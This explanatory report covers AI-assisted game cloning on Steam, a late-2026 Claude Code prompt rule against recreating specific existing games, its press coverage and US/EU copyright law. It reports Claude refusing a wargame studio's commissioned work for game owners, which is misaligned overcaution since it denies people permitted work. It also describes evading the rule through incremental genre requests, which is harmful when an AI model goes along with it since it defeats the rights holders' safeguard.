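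Other developers received threats. Takashi Mochibe, who was making the role-playing game *Dragon's Chronicles*, published an email demanding $200 worth of Steam items within 24 hours. The sender claimed, without offering proof, to have rebuilt the game with AI and to be ready to release it first. Weasel Pit had reported a nearly identical demand over *Iron Pilgrim* on 30 September, and Psicodart Games received one over *Circusar* on 2 October. Mochibe suspected mass phishing and replied in public, "Isn't that pretty cheap?" No studio has reported paying. The low price and repeated wording support Mochibe's suspicion, so the emails are weak evidence that anyone had made the clones, but they do show that the senders thought developers might believe the threat.

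A developer raised the emails with Valve on 27 October at Steam Indie Connect, an event in South Korea. Tom Giardino of Valve's Steam business team had not heard of them. Giardino said extortion was mainly a matter for investigators, but Valve wanted developers to report cases so it could look into them and try to help. Valve would not restrict games made with AI, because it did not want to be "gatekeepers" over the tools developers use.

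Lee (2026), in *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones*, gives the reasoning behind this. Giardino argued that people had always spotted ideas at Next Fest and quickly made similar games, and that AI had only sped this up. Valve compared clones to piracy, where it has never relied heavily on copy protection and has instead tried to make the legitimate version the best one. For a small studio, that means building a community that knows whose game it is, and continuing to add features and personality instead of relying on one easily copied mechanic.

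This advice is reasonable for a game that is already on sale and has players, but less useful to a team like YNOT, which had only two people and no released game to improve. Giardino acknowledged that a community takes time to build. Valve's usual launch preparation also includes public demos, playtests and Next Fest, which all give a cloner more to work from. If the cloner also has an agent, adding features may not keep the original ahead for long.

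Valve's other answers were about the number of poor games on Steam. Marc Wilkinson, also of the business team, said that Next Fest shows games almost at random for the first two days, before personal recommendations begin. Valve knows that some low-quality games get attention this way and accepts it to give every game a fair share. A clone gets the same share in those two days as the game it copies. After that, a game's visibility on Steam depends on how many people buy and play it, so an original with loyal players should do better than a hasty copy.

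No report on these Steam cases links a clone to Claude. A rule in Claude Code might have slowed some cloners, but it could not protect a studio from someone using another company's model.

### Preservation, access and learning

Supporters of fan ports say the ports keep old games playable. Old consoles wear out, and new ones often can't run their games. Fans can port a decompiled game to current machines and add support for wide screens, higher frame rates and modern controllers. Koebler lists other reasons for decompiling games. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, look for glitches they can use. Modders want code that is easier to change, archivists want to recreate source code that may be lost, and some people simply enjoy the challenge.

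Bhutia supports the preservation case with an estimate that about 87 percent of games launched before 2010 are "critically endangered". The number comes from the *Survey of the Video Game Reissue Market in the United States*, which Phil Salvador wrote for the Video Game History Foundation in 2023. Salvador found that people could still buy about 13 percent of a sample of 1,500 games released in the United States before 2010 new in some form. For games from before 1985, the share was under 3 percent.

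The survey measured whether games were on sale. A game it counted as "endangered" may survive in thousands of second-hand copies and in private collections, although playing it may require old hardware or an unauthorised download. The survey also covered only American releases and counted famous and little-played games equally. It shows that publishers have left most old games out of print, but not that 87 percent of them are about to disappear.

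Many of the games copied in October were in no such danger. *Minecraft* and *Fortnite* are among the most popular games in the world, and *Slay the Spire 2* was new. Official ports of the first two *Black Ops* games were selling well that month, according to VGC's *COD Black Ops 1 and 2 dev says it’s ‘hard to watch’* (2026). *The Simpsons: Hit and Run*, long out of print, is a better example for the preservationists. *Bloodborne* falls in between, because people could still buy it but could not play it on a PC without a workaround.

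AI could help obscure games the most. Decompiling a game by hand takes years of volunteer work, and volunteers choose games they love, so obscure titles rarely get attention. With an agent, a project needs less enthusiasm from volunteers. The 1999 online game that Anthropic presented in its own conference talk is this kind of project. Posts about famous games attract far more viewers, however, and *Fallout: New York* had over 3.5 million views within days.

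Decompilation is harder to defend as a way of learning when an agent does the work. Street wrote that decompilation communities had always seen research as their main purpose, with ports as a welcome extra. Someone who leaves 17 agents running may end up with the same files as someone who spent a year matching functions, but know very little about how the game handles movement or memory. The files can still be useful to other people if the code is readable, and an agent can explain code to a beginner. How much anyone learns probably depends more on what they want from the project than on whether they use AI.

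The main objection is that the people who made a game should have a say in what happens to it, and should be paid if it still earns money. At a big publisher, the creators often don't own the game. A developer of the original *Black Ops* games found it "hard to watch" the official ports sell while the creators received nothing. A free browser version wouldn't have paid them either. At a two-person studio like YNOT, the creators own the game, so they lose income directly when a clone takes away sales.

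## The rule found in Claude Code and confirmed on 30 October 2026

The October rule became public on Friday 30 October, when Chasm posted it on X under the headline "ANTHROPIC IS CRACKING DOWN ON VIDEO GAME REWRITES". Chasm quoted the rule and included a screenshot of a Claude Code configuration file. Chasm also wrote that the rule had arrived around 27 October under the flag `tengu_heron_brook`, and claimed that no setting turned it off. Osmani confirmed the rule's two sentences the same day, but some of the press treated it as unconfirmed until Sunday.

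### From the first post to the press reports

X gives each post a number that encodes the time of posting, so the order of events is clear. Chasm posted at about 07:00 UTC. Parreno's report, apparently the first in the press, followed at 10:54 and presented the rule as fact. Parreno also linked the rule to a self-check that Anthropic had introduced against cyberattacks, reasoning that such a check would cover anything illegal, including copied games. Osmani's statement does not support that link.

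VPNLab.io's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026), published the same day, was more careful and attributed claims about the rule to users throughout. By that evening, Chasm's post had passed 1.2 million views. The Russian technology site Habr and the news site Crypto Briefing had also covered the story, both without a statement from Anthropic.

Osmani replied to Chasm at about 16:58 UTC, ten hours after the original post. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported no official statement. The site later said it had published the article on Friday and that Osmani replied soon after, so this was probably accurate when the article appeared.

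By Saturday morning in Europe, a Japanese trade site had reported the confirmation in すずきり (2026), *Anthropic「Claude Code」、既存ゲームの再現を制限*. Many English-language outlets took longer. On Sunday 1 November, almost 45 hours after Osmani's reply, Constantin (2026) wrote in The Next Web that Anthropic had not announced a change (*Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). Seven hours later, Takahashi quoted Osmani's statement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* and several other reports followed on Monday.

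The delay probably arose because Osmani made the statement from an individual employee's account, in a reply under another person's post, just before a weekend. Constantin checked Claude Code's changelog, which did not mention the rule. For the claim that there was no official statement, Constantin relied on the first Tom's Hardware article, which Osmani's reply had since made out of date.

Constantin was right in the narrow sense that Anthropic had not announced the rule, only confirmed it after a user made it public. But readers of The Next Web could easily have concluded that Anthropic had still not commented. Takahashi reports that an Anthropic spokesperson referred the trade site Game Developer to Osmani's post, which removed any doubt about whether he spoke for the company.

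### The wording

The October rule consists of a permission and a prohibition. The permission begins "Do build original games, games in a genre" and also covers games made from the user's own designs and assets. The prohibition reads "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game, even if it is renamed", and it also applies when the copy is called original.

Anthropic had a good reason to include the permission, since some subagents had taken April's malware reminder as a ban on all editing. Under the October rule, a model working on a platformer has an explicit instruction to keep working.

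The rule allows "games in a genre", so anyone can use a genre's conventions. A user can ask for a farming game with crops, seasons and a village, but not for *Stardew Valley*. Requests that mention both a genre and a title, such as Takahashi's "match-3 game like Candy Crush", are harder to judge. The rule doesn't define how closely a game must resemble another to count as a recreation, so the model has to decide.

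The rule refers to the user's own designs and assets, but the model usually can't check whose they are. Artwork looks the same whether the user drew it, bought it online or extracted it from somebody else's game. "Own" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the user made the material or that the user has the right to use it, and for an employee or freelancer these often differ.

The word "recreation" in the prohibition best fits a clone, but reporters read it more broadly. GamesRadar+ expected the rule to stop recompilations and PC ports, and Parreno's headline described the rule as a crackdown on ports and decompilations. The rule contains none of those terms. A model would probably count a port as a recreation, because the result is the same game on another machine. Decompilation is less clear, because it doesn't always produce a new version of the game. A mod fits even less well, unless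 it rebuilds one game inside another.

"Specific" limits the prohibition to particular titles, but Anthropic set no limit on the "existing game" by age, owner or medium. The wording isn't restricted to video games, so it covers chess. It also covers *Pong*, which many beginners program as an exercise. A sensible reading would allow both, but the model has to infer that. It's also unclear whether "existing" covers a game its developer has shown only in a short clip, like Holmér's rotating *Tetris*.

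The last part of the prohibition prevents users from getting around it simply by giving a copy a new title, or by describing another studio's game feature by feature and assuring the model that the idea is original. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) adds altered metadata to the list of disguises, but the text mentions only the name and the claim to be original. This part of the rule also makes things harder for honest users whose games happen to resemble others, because they can offer little besides an assurance of originality, and Anthropic has told the model that such an assurance doesn't settle the matter.

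### Osmani's description of the rule

Osmani described the change as a two-sentence addition to the prompt that Claude Code uses with Opus 5.5, intended to "steer it away from recreating someone else's specific game". Osmani said the rule was added because using Claude to infringe intellectual property (IP) breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Original games, genre games and games made from the user's own designs and assets were "meant to keep working", according to Osmani, and Anthropic would keep adjusting the rule.

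The rule does not include the words "someone else's", so it differs from Osmani's description when a developer wants to remake a game they published ten years ago. Osmani's description would not restrict that project. The rule permits it as a game from the user's own designs but also prohibits it as a recreation of a specific existing game. Anthropic did not say which sentence takes precedence. The model would have had only the rule as guidance unless someone also showed it Osmani's post.

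The table applies both versions to the cases the rule leaves open, and to two clear cases for comparison. A game is in the public domain if no one holds copyright in it.

| Project | Wording of the rule | Osmani's description |
| - | - | - |
| New platformer with the user's own art | Permitted | Permitted |
| Renamed copy of another studio's game | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Remake of the user's own earlier game | Both sentences apply | Permitted |
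| Port made by a contractor for the game's owner | Prohibited if read literally | Unclear: someone else's game, but no infringement |
| Fan port of another company's game | Prohibited if a port is a recreation | Probably prohibited |
| Mod for another company's game | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chess or another public-domain game | Prohibited if read literally | Probably permitted, since nobody owns it |

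The gap may be a drafting mistake. Anthropic may have assumed, as a human colleague would, that "existing game" meant somebody else's. Adding "somebody else's" to the prohibition would have settled the case of the remake but not the contractor's port, for which the model would also need information about the owner's permission.

Osmani also invited people to report mistakes, writing "if Claude turns down something that's yours, send it my way". While Anthropic was still changing the rule, this gave developers a direct way to reach someone who worked on the product, but only if they saw one reply on X and realised that the rule had caused their refusal. The word "yours" again leaves out contractors, whose projects belong to clients.

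"Steer" is a more modest word than several headlines used. *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games* (Kicevski, 2026) describes the sentences as guidance that does not guarantee the assistant will refuse every request to copy a game. That is true of any instruction that only the model enforces. A picture caption in Leong's article mentions filters "within Opus 5.5", but Anthropic had put the text in Claude Code's prompt and had not said that it changed the model.

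### What rests on users' reports

Osmani's statement establishes the model and the purpose of the rule. Osmani did not repeat the rule's wording, but the statement makes it close to certain, because it was a reply to the post that showed the text, gave the same number of sentences, and listed the same three kinds of permitted game in the same order.

The exact day Anthropic added the sentences is less certain. Osmani did not give a date, and "around Oct 27" comes from Chasm. The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, which makes digital versions of board wargames, gave the same date in a complaint on GitHub. But the owner filed the complaint on 30 October, the day Chasm's post spread, and may have taken the date from that post. Late October is a safe conclusion, since Chasm had the text by the morning of the 30th.

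Osmani did not mention the flag either, but Chasm's claim has some support. In July, users running Opus 5 had found another instruction in the part of the prompt that this flag fills, according to VPNLab.io. It barred the model from starting subagents unless the user asked, and it overrode project settings that required them. Several developers lost hours before they found the cause. So Anthropic had already used that part of the prompt to change how one model behaved in Claude Code, as the October rule did.

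VPNLab.io checked one of its own installations, version 2.1.310, on 30 October and found no value saved under the flag's name. This is weak evidence against Chasm. An Anthropic employee had explained in May that the company tests some prompt changes on some of its users before releasing them to everyone, and this installation may not have been in the test group. matheusmoreira had also found that Claude Code fetches added text in a separate request at startup, so the text could have come that way. VPNLab.io checked only the saved flag settings.

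The weakest part of Chasm's post is its claim that nobody could turn the rule off, since two opt-out variables had been known since May. However, according to the researcher who demonstrated the channel, opting out does not delete text that Claude Code has already saved on disk. A user who received the rule on 27 October and opted out on 30 October might therefore also have had to find and remove the saved copy. One of the variables also switches off automatic updates.

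Some developers may have avoided the rule by accident. On 26 October, Anthropic changed Claude Code's extension for the code editor VS Code so that it doesn't fetch feature flags when the editor's telemetry setting is off. If Chasm was right about the flag, developers who had that setting off and had updated the extension in time would probably never have received the two sentences.

Checking for the rule became easier on 14 October, when Claude Code began storing the system prompt of each request in the session transcripts on the user's computer. VPNLab.io also suggested asking the agent whether its instructions mentioned games, which had worked for the people who found the July instruction. The stored prompt is better evidence because a model can misquote its instructions, and asking about banned games introduces the subject into the session.

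### Other products, other models and the changelog

Osmani named only Claude Code and Opus 5.5, and none of the reports shows the rule anywhere else. It therefore seems not to have applied to Anthropic's chat apps, or to people who used Opus 5.5 through another company's program, which would supply its own system prompt. Presumably it also didn't apply to Claude Code users who switched to a different model, but that is an inference from Osmani's wording, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same request on two models.

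Anthropic's usage policy applies to more than Claude Code, and according to VPNLab.io, it does not contain the rule. This is consistent with Osmani's claim, which was only that infringement is against the policy. But a developer who had read Anthropic's published terms carefully could not have known that Claude Code would refuse to recreate a specific game.

Anthropic's changelog for 14 October to 10 November does not mention the introduction or revision of a rule about games, although it includes very small changes. On 27 October, the day the rule reportedly appeared, Anthropic recorded that messages about usage limits would now call the five-hour window the "5-hour limit" instead of the "session limit".

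The changelog probably omits the rule because it tracks new versions of the program, and a change behind a server-side flag doesn't need a new version. That is not a good reason to leave the rule out, since a user whose request for a game is refused would find a note about the cause more useful than one about the name of a time limit.

### First reactions

Parreno welcomed the rule as an example that other AI companies should presumably follow, and expected them to do so to avoid lawsuits. The games platform Roblox was also acting against copies at the end of October, and had just removed AI-made versions of *Halo* and *Left 4 Dead*.

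Kicevski did not take a side but gave some reasons why developers might want such a rule. The latest Steam Next Fest had twice as many demos as the one before, and AI-assisted games accounted for most of the increase. On 17 October, the independent developer Sos Sosowski had asked on Bluesky how anyone was supposed to survive in the current market. Kicevski connects the question with a similarly named game that had appeared beside Sosowski's in Steam's search results. These events explain why some studios wanted AI companies to act, though they do not show that Claude Code made the competing games.

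The owner of Conflict Simulations, whose commissioned work Claude Code had refused, called the October rule a "blanket category rule against 'games'". That misdescribes the text, because Anthropic explicitly permitted most kinds of game. The owner also argued that the rule could not distinguish piracy from professional work for somebody who owned the game. This complaint is stronger, because the wording has no exception for permission or a licence.

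A commenter on the same GitHub thread disagreed, arguing that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered port unless it was for the rights holders. The two were partly talking about different kinds of ownership. The company's clients own copies of the board games, which doesn't mean they own the rights to the designs. Neither Anthropic's text nor Osmani's statement makes that distinction.

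VPNLab.io objected mainly to the secrecy. If the screenshot was accurate, it wrote, Anthropic had changed what its agent would build "without telling anyone", through a channel most users had never heard of. Osmani confirmed that the rule was real, but only after Chasm's post, so the criticism still applied. People who approve of a limit on copying could make the same objection. A short public notice would not have made copying any easier, because the rule did not depend on secrecy.

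Leong described legitimate developers as "furious", and Tom's Hardware reported heavy criticism from software developers. Both articles are evidence that some developers were angry, but not of how many. Complaints on GitHub and X come mostly from people with a problem, and studios that welcomed the limits on copying had little reason to post. Some of the criticism was about blocked reverse-engineering tasks, which users often attributed to the same change.

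Other writers doubted that the rule would achieve much. すずきり asked in the headline whether it would be effective, and GamesRadar+ said it remained to be seen whether people would find a way around it. One way around it is to ask for a game in the same genre and then request changes one at a time until it matches the original, without ever naming the original. Each request could look permissible on its own, so the model would have to recognise the game from the combined result.

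## Copyright law on game copies and the reason Anthropic gave

Osmani's reason for the October rule was that using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The policy does prohibit this, but recreating a game isn't always infringement. US copyright law lets anyone reuse a game's rules but protects the way a particular game presents them, so a recreation that copies only the rules can be lawful, while a new game in the same genre can infringe if it copies another game's presentation.

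### The usage policy on intellectual property

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to "infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party". The clause is in a list of illegal activities and doesn't mention games. It adds no restrictions beyond the law, so someone who recreates a game without infringing anyone's rights has not breached it.

This version of the policy took effect on 12 November, so an older one was in force when Osmani replied to Chasm. But the clause was probably not new. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, had a copy of the new version on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by 21 October, and the page's summary of the changes doesn't mention intellectual property. Anthropic's terms of service also contain a nearly identical ban.

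Under the policy, triggering one of Anthropic's automatic safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation". The same should apply to a refusal under the October rule, since the model usually can't verify who owns a game. Users doing security or life-science work can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs. The policy lists no such program for people who own a game or hold a licence to it, although they could often prove their rights with a contract.

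### Ideas and expression

US copyright law protects a video game's code as a literary work and its pictures and sounds as an audiovisual work, so a copier can infringe one without copying the other. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". This exclusion covers a game's rules, such as what the player may do and how the player wins.

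In *Tetris Holding, LLC v. Xio Interactive* (2012), the federal judge Freda Wolfson called this distinction "simple to state" but "difficult to apply". She cited Judge Learned Hand, who concluded in 1960 that such decisions must "inevitably be ad hoc".

Many courts use a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 software case. A court first describes the original work in increasingly general terms to separate its ideas from the details. It then removes everything copyright doesn't protect and compares what is left with the alleged copy.

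Two doctrines help courts identify the unprotected elements to remove. Under the merger doctrine, expression is unprotected if there are very few ways to express the idea. Under *scènes à faire* (French for "scenes that must be done"), stock elements of a subject get little or no protection. In 2005, a court comparing two arcade golf games protected their displays only against virtually identical copying, because a realistic golf game needs clubs, sand traps and some indication of the wind.

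### Three disputes over cloned games

A small company called Xio Interactive made *Mino*, the iPhone game with the pieces, board and rules of *Tetris*. Xio had asked for a licence, and Tetris Holding had refused. Xio then researched copyright law, took legal advice and copied everything it believed the law left free. Tetris Holding sued and listed 14 copied elements, including the seven playing pieces and the layout of the multiplayer screen. Xio admitted the copying but argued that all of it concerned the game's rules and functions.

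Wolfson ruled for Tetris Holding. She accepted that anyone may make a game in which pieces built from squares fall, the player rotates them, and full lines disappear. But she held that the expression in *Tetris* included the style, shapes and movement of the pieces, the exact board size of 10 squares by 20, and the shadow that shows where a piece will land. Merger did not apply, because Xio's own expert agreed that a designer could draw the pieces in an almost unlimited number of ways. *Scènes à faire* did not apply, because *Tetris* doesn't depict anything in the real world. As an example of what Xio could have done, Wolfson gave Nintendo's *Dr. Mario*, which uses the rules of *Tetris* but with pills and viruses.

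The ruling probably protects a little of how *Tetris* plays as well as how it looks, because different shapes or a wider board would change the play. But the copying in this case was extreme. Wolfson thought an ordinary user could not tell the two games' screens apart, and noted that some of the smaller similarities might not have been infringement on their own. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a trial court.

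*Yeti Town* looked less like the game it was modeled on, *Triple Town* by the studio Spry Fox. In *Triple Town*, the player combines three matching objects into a larger one while bears get in the way. Spry Fox had discussed an iPhone version with 6waves Lolapps and given it confidential access to the game. The company then released *Yeti Town*, which replaced the bears with yetis and the grass with snow.

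According to Goldman's *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons*, the court found in September 2012 that copyright did not protect the six-by-six grid, the prices in the game's shop or the awarding of coins. It still refused to dismiss the case because it thought the games' settings and sequences of objects could make them similar enough for infringement. In *Triple Town*, grass became a bush, then a tree, then a hut, while in *Yeti Town* a sapling became a tree, then a tent, then a cabin.

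Goldman, a law professor, found the ruling "both illuminating and confusing", because the court had removed most of what Spry Fox relied on and then let the claim continue. The ruling is also weaker authority than the *Tetris* decision, because the court was deciding only whether the claim was plausible if the allegations were true. The companies settled the next month, and Spry Fox received the rights to both games.

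A lawsuit over *Bang!*, a card game in which players take secret roles in a Western, had the opposite result. The game's publisher, DaVinci Editrice, sued over a Chinese game, *Legends of the Three Kingdoms*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014) described the Chinese game as using "essentially the same rules, methods of play, and roles", with characters from ancient China. The court rejected the part of the claim based on the rules but allowed the part based on the roles and characters to continue.

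DaVinci lost that part too, in 2016. MCV's *Game mechanics cannot be protected by copyright* reports that the court did not find the art and other expressive elements similar enough, and did not count the mechanics as expression. The rules determined what a character in *Bang!* could do, and the game had no fixed story to develop the character beyond a type.

Copyright can protect characters with more personality. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Guile from the fighting game *Street Fighter* is distinctive enough to qualify, and the protection extends to his "sonic boom" attack. Someone who copies the rules of *Street Fighter* may therefore still infringe by copying too much of Guile in a new fighter.

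### When reverse engineering is lawful

Xio lost the copyright case over *Tetris* even though it had not copied the game's source code. Makers of "clean room" clones, who avoid copying the program, can likewise lose if they copy the pictures and sounds.

People who decompile a game have a different problem, because they have to copy the program to study it. In two decisions, the federal appeals court for the western United States has allowed this in some circumstances. Both relied on fair use, a defence under which courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

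In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers disassembled several Sega games to learn how a cartridge communicates with the console, and Accolade used their written findings to make its own games. The court held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected parts and the copier has a legitimate reason to study them.

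In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that ran PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court again found fair use, even though Sony could lose some console sales to the program.

Both companies used what they learned to make their own products. But publishing a matching decompilation probably means publishing a version of the original game, which is much harder to defend than studying the game in private. Hobbyists can argue that their purpose is research or preservation and that players must supply their own copy of the art and sound, but neither decision settles that argument.

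The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the law behind the takedown notices, also prohibits breaking technical locks, such as encryption, that control access to a work (Section 1201). One exception lets a lawful user break a lock to make an independently created program work with the original. Temporary exemptions cover other cases, including some games whose owners have shut down the required servers. These exemptions permit breaking the lock, but not publishing a copy of the game.

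A game's licence may also forbid reverse engineering. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), volunteers had reverse-engineered Blizzard's online service, Battle.net, to build a free alternative. Another federal appeals court enforced the licence they had accepted. It also denied them the section 1201 exception, in part because their server let people play pirated copies.

The dispute closest to the projects of October 2026 began in 2021, when Take-Two, which owns *Grand Theft Auto*, sued hobbyist programmers for copyright infringement. They had reconstructed the source code of *Grand Theft Auto III* and *Vice City* and published it on GitHub. The programmers claimed fair use, arguing that they wanted the games to run on more systems and with fewer bugs. The case ended without a ruling on that defence, so it remains unclear whether anyone may publish a decompiled game.

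EU law is clearer about when someone may study a program, but it does not allow more copying. Under the 2009 software directive, a lawful user may decompile the parts of a program needed to make an independently created program work with it, and a contract cannot take that right away. The user may not use the results to make a program with substantially similar expression. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors. Neither right would cover publishing a complete port of someone else's game.

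### Comparing the law with the October rule

The October rule would have given different results from the courts for some of the games they have considered. The table shows how a model would probably have read the rule.

| Game | Earlier game | Outcome in court | Probable result under the October rule |
| - | - | - | - |
| *Mino* | *Tetris* | Infringement | Prohibited |
| *Yeti Town* | *Triple Town* | Plausible claim, then a settlement | Probably prohibited |
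| *Legends of the Three Kingdoms* | *Bang!* | No infringement | Probably prohibited if the user named *Bang!* |
| *Meteors* | *Asteroids* | No infringement | Probably prohibited if the user named *Asteroids* |
| *K.C. Munchkin!* | *Pac-Man* | An appeals court barred sales | Possibly permitted as a maze game |
| *Galaxian* | *Space Invaders* | Similar only in the idea | Permitted as a genre game |

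The maker of *Meteors* admitted taking the idea of *Asteroids*, and a court allowed the game in 1981 because copyright doesn't protect ideas. A user who asked Claude Code for "*Asteroids* with new graphics" would be asking for much the same thing. The October rule has no exception for someone who copies a game's rules and replaces everything else.

Anthropic's limits have no exception for fair use, although a court might excuse a copy that a student makes as an exercise and never publishes. Some old games may also have little expression that copyright can protect. The US Copyright Office refused to register *Breakout*, a game of simple shapes, and in 1992 an appeals court told the office to reconsider.

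*K.C. Munchkin!* was more than a renamed *Pac-Man*, since Philips changed the mazes and let the dots move, but the court still found that Philips had taken too much of the characters. Someone could make a similar mistake under the October rule by asking for "a maze game with a round hero who eats dots and flees from ghosts". The rule also allows the user's own assets, but that is no protection either, because Nintendo still owns the character of Mario when a user draws him by hand.

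Patents and trademarks are also intellectual property, and a patent can cover game mechanics that copyright does not protect. Nintendo patented the mechanics of *Dr. Mario*. In 2024, Nintendo and The Pokémon Company sued the studio behind *Palworld*, a game about collecting creatures, for patent infringement in Japan. A game in an existing genre could therefore infringe a patent even if it looks original, and a model is unlikely to detect this unless somebody asks it to search for patents.

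Anthropic could reasonably choose a rule simpler than the law. Judges disagree about cloned games even after months of argument, and Claude Code has to decide during an ordinary programming job. Goldman doubted in 2012 that developers would get definitive guidance soon, if ever. But a broad rule of this kind is a precaution that will also stop some lawful work, a point missing from Osmani's explanation.

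### An AI company's liability for users' copies

Takahashi suggested that Anthropic might want to reduce its liability for copyright violations. Osmani did not give that reason, so it is a guess, though a natural one. It is more plausible if a court could hold Anthropic responsible for a game that a user copied with Claude Code.

A copyright owner could try to hold the company responsible in three ways:

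| Type of liability | What the owner must show |
| - | - |
| Direct | The company itself made or distributed the copy |
| Contributory | The company intended people to use its service to infringe |
| Vicarious | The company profited directly from the infringement and could have supervised the infringer |

The leading decision on contributory liability is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers illegally sharing songs. In the period at issue, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

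On 25 March, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Seven of them joined an opinion that lets a copyright owner prove the necessary intent only by showing that the company encouraged people to infringe or tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older test under which a company could be liable if it knew of the infringement and contributed materially to it.

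Claude Code has lawful uses, and Anthropic's terms forbid infringement, as Cox's did. A game's copyright owner would therefore need evidence that Anthropic had encouraged people to copy games. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the Cox decision will generally make such suits against AI companies harder to win. Anthropic added its rule seven months after the decision reduced this legal risk.

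Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to limiting contributory liability to those two routes. She also noted that the file-sharing companies in *Grokster*, a 2005 case, had declined to filter out infringing files, which counted against them along with their advertising. A rule against recreating games could therefore help Anthropic show that it doesn't encourage copying. But under the majority's opinion, a company is not liable merely because it has no such filter.

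Vicarious liability may be the greater risk. The Supreme Court did not consider it in *Cox*, and the copyright owner doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the infringement. Cox could not see or directly control what individual subscribers were doing. Anthropic runs the model, monitors use and can suspend accounts, so it would be harder for Anthropic to deny that it could supervise users. Adding the rule also showed that the company could try to stop recreations.

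The owner would still have to prove a direct profit. The appeals court in *Cox* found none, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many Claude Code users also pay a flat fee, while others pay for the tokens they use. Even for users who pay by token, the owner would probably have to show that the ability to copy games attracted customers.

*Cox* does not protect a company that makes the copy itself. A copyright owner could argue that Anthropic does this, because Claude writes the code on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could reply that the user decides what to make. In 2008, an appeals court accepted a similar argument about a cable company's remote video recorder, holding that the customer who pressed the button had made the copy. But a recorder copies only the programme the customer selects, while Claude can supply thousands of details that the user never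 mentioned.

Copyright owners have made the argument about other AI products. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image generator, over pictures of their characters, alleging both direct and secondary infringement. That November, a court in Munich held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple requests. The ruling was a first-instance decision under German law, and it fits a user who types "make me *Tetris*" better than one who directs an agent for weeks and supplies the original program.

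The possible damages for copying games are probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so the maximum for 100 games would ordinarily be $15 million. An owner who can prove larger losses may claim those instead, and a court order to change the product could cost more than either.

### The lyrics agreement and the books settlement

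Anthropic had already agreed to limit Claude's output in one copyright case. In October 2023, music publishers including Universal Music and Concord sued Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics and reproducing them in replies. In January 2025, the court approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and apply them to new models. If the publishers report that the guardrails have failed, Anthropic must investigate and tell them in writing what it will do. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

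Like this agreement, the October rule limits what Claude produces. But lyrics are fixed texts, so a program can compare a reply with the original word by word. A cloned game may share no code with the original, and the resemblance may become clear only when somebody plays it. The lyrics agreement also gives the copyright owners a formal way to report failures, while developers had only Osmani's invitation on X. Osmani mentioned neither the lyrics case nor any agreement with a game publisher, so any claim that they influenced the rule is an inference.

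The link with Anthropic's $1.5 billion books settlement is weaker. Blake presents the October rule as following that settlement, which Anthropic reached with authors in September 2025. The rule did come later, but the case was about how Anthropic obtained the books. In June 2025, the judge had ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books.

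Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require Anthropic to restrict Claude's output, and it left authors free to sue over infringing output. The settlement may have made the company more cautious about copyright, but Anthropic has not connected it with the rule on games.

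## Game developers whose legitimate work was refused

Copyright law allows some recreations that the October rule prohibited, so the rule probably stopped some lawful work. It is hard to establish how much. The press has reported only one developer's account in any detail, and it is uncertain whether that developer's work was lawful.

### The Conflict Simulations case

Conflict Simulations LLC makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. A board wargame simulates a battle or campaign, typically with a printed map, cardboard counters for military units and a long rulebook. Making a digital version means turning the rulebook into code, the kind of slow, detailed work people give to Claude Code.

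On 30 October, the company's owner filed issue 106167 on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker. Constantin reports the following order of events, part of which the owner added in a later update:

1. The rule reportedly arrived around 27 October, and Claude Code kept working on the company's projects.
2. The owner asked Claude to check whether the rule affected those projects.
3. Claude then began refusing the work, citing an instruction against reproducing games.
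4. The owner started new sessions on the same code, and Claude refused in those too.

One explanation is that the two sentences were in the prompt from the start, but the model didn't apply them to the work because a request to correct how far a tank battalion can move looks like ordinary programming. The owner's question then led the model to compare the whole project with the rule. Read literally, the rule covers a digital version of a published wargame, since that is a recreation of a specific existing game.

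The rule may also have reached the owner's computer later than 27 October, since the owner could have taken that date from Chasm's post. Or the owner may have introduced the rule by pasting its wording into the question. The session transcripts could show which happened, because Claude Code had been storing the system prompt in them since mid-October, but nobody seems to have published them.

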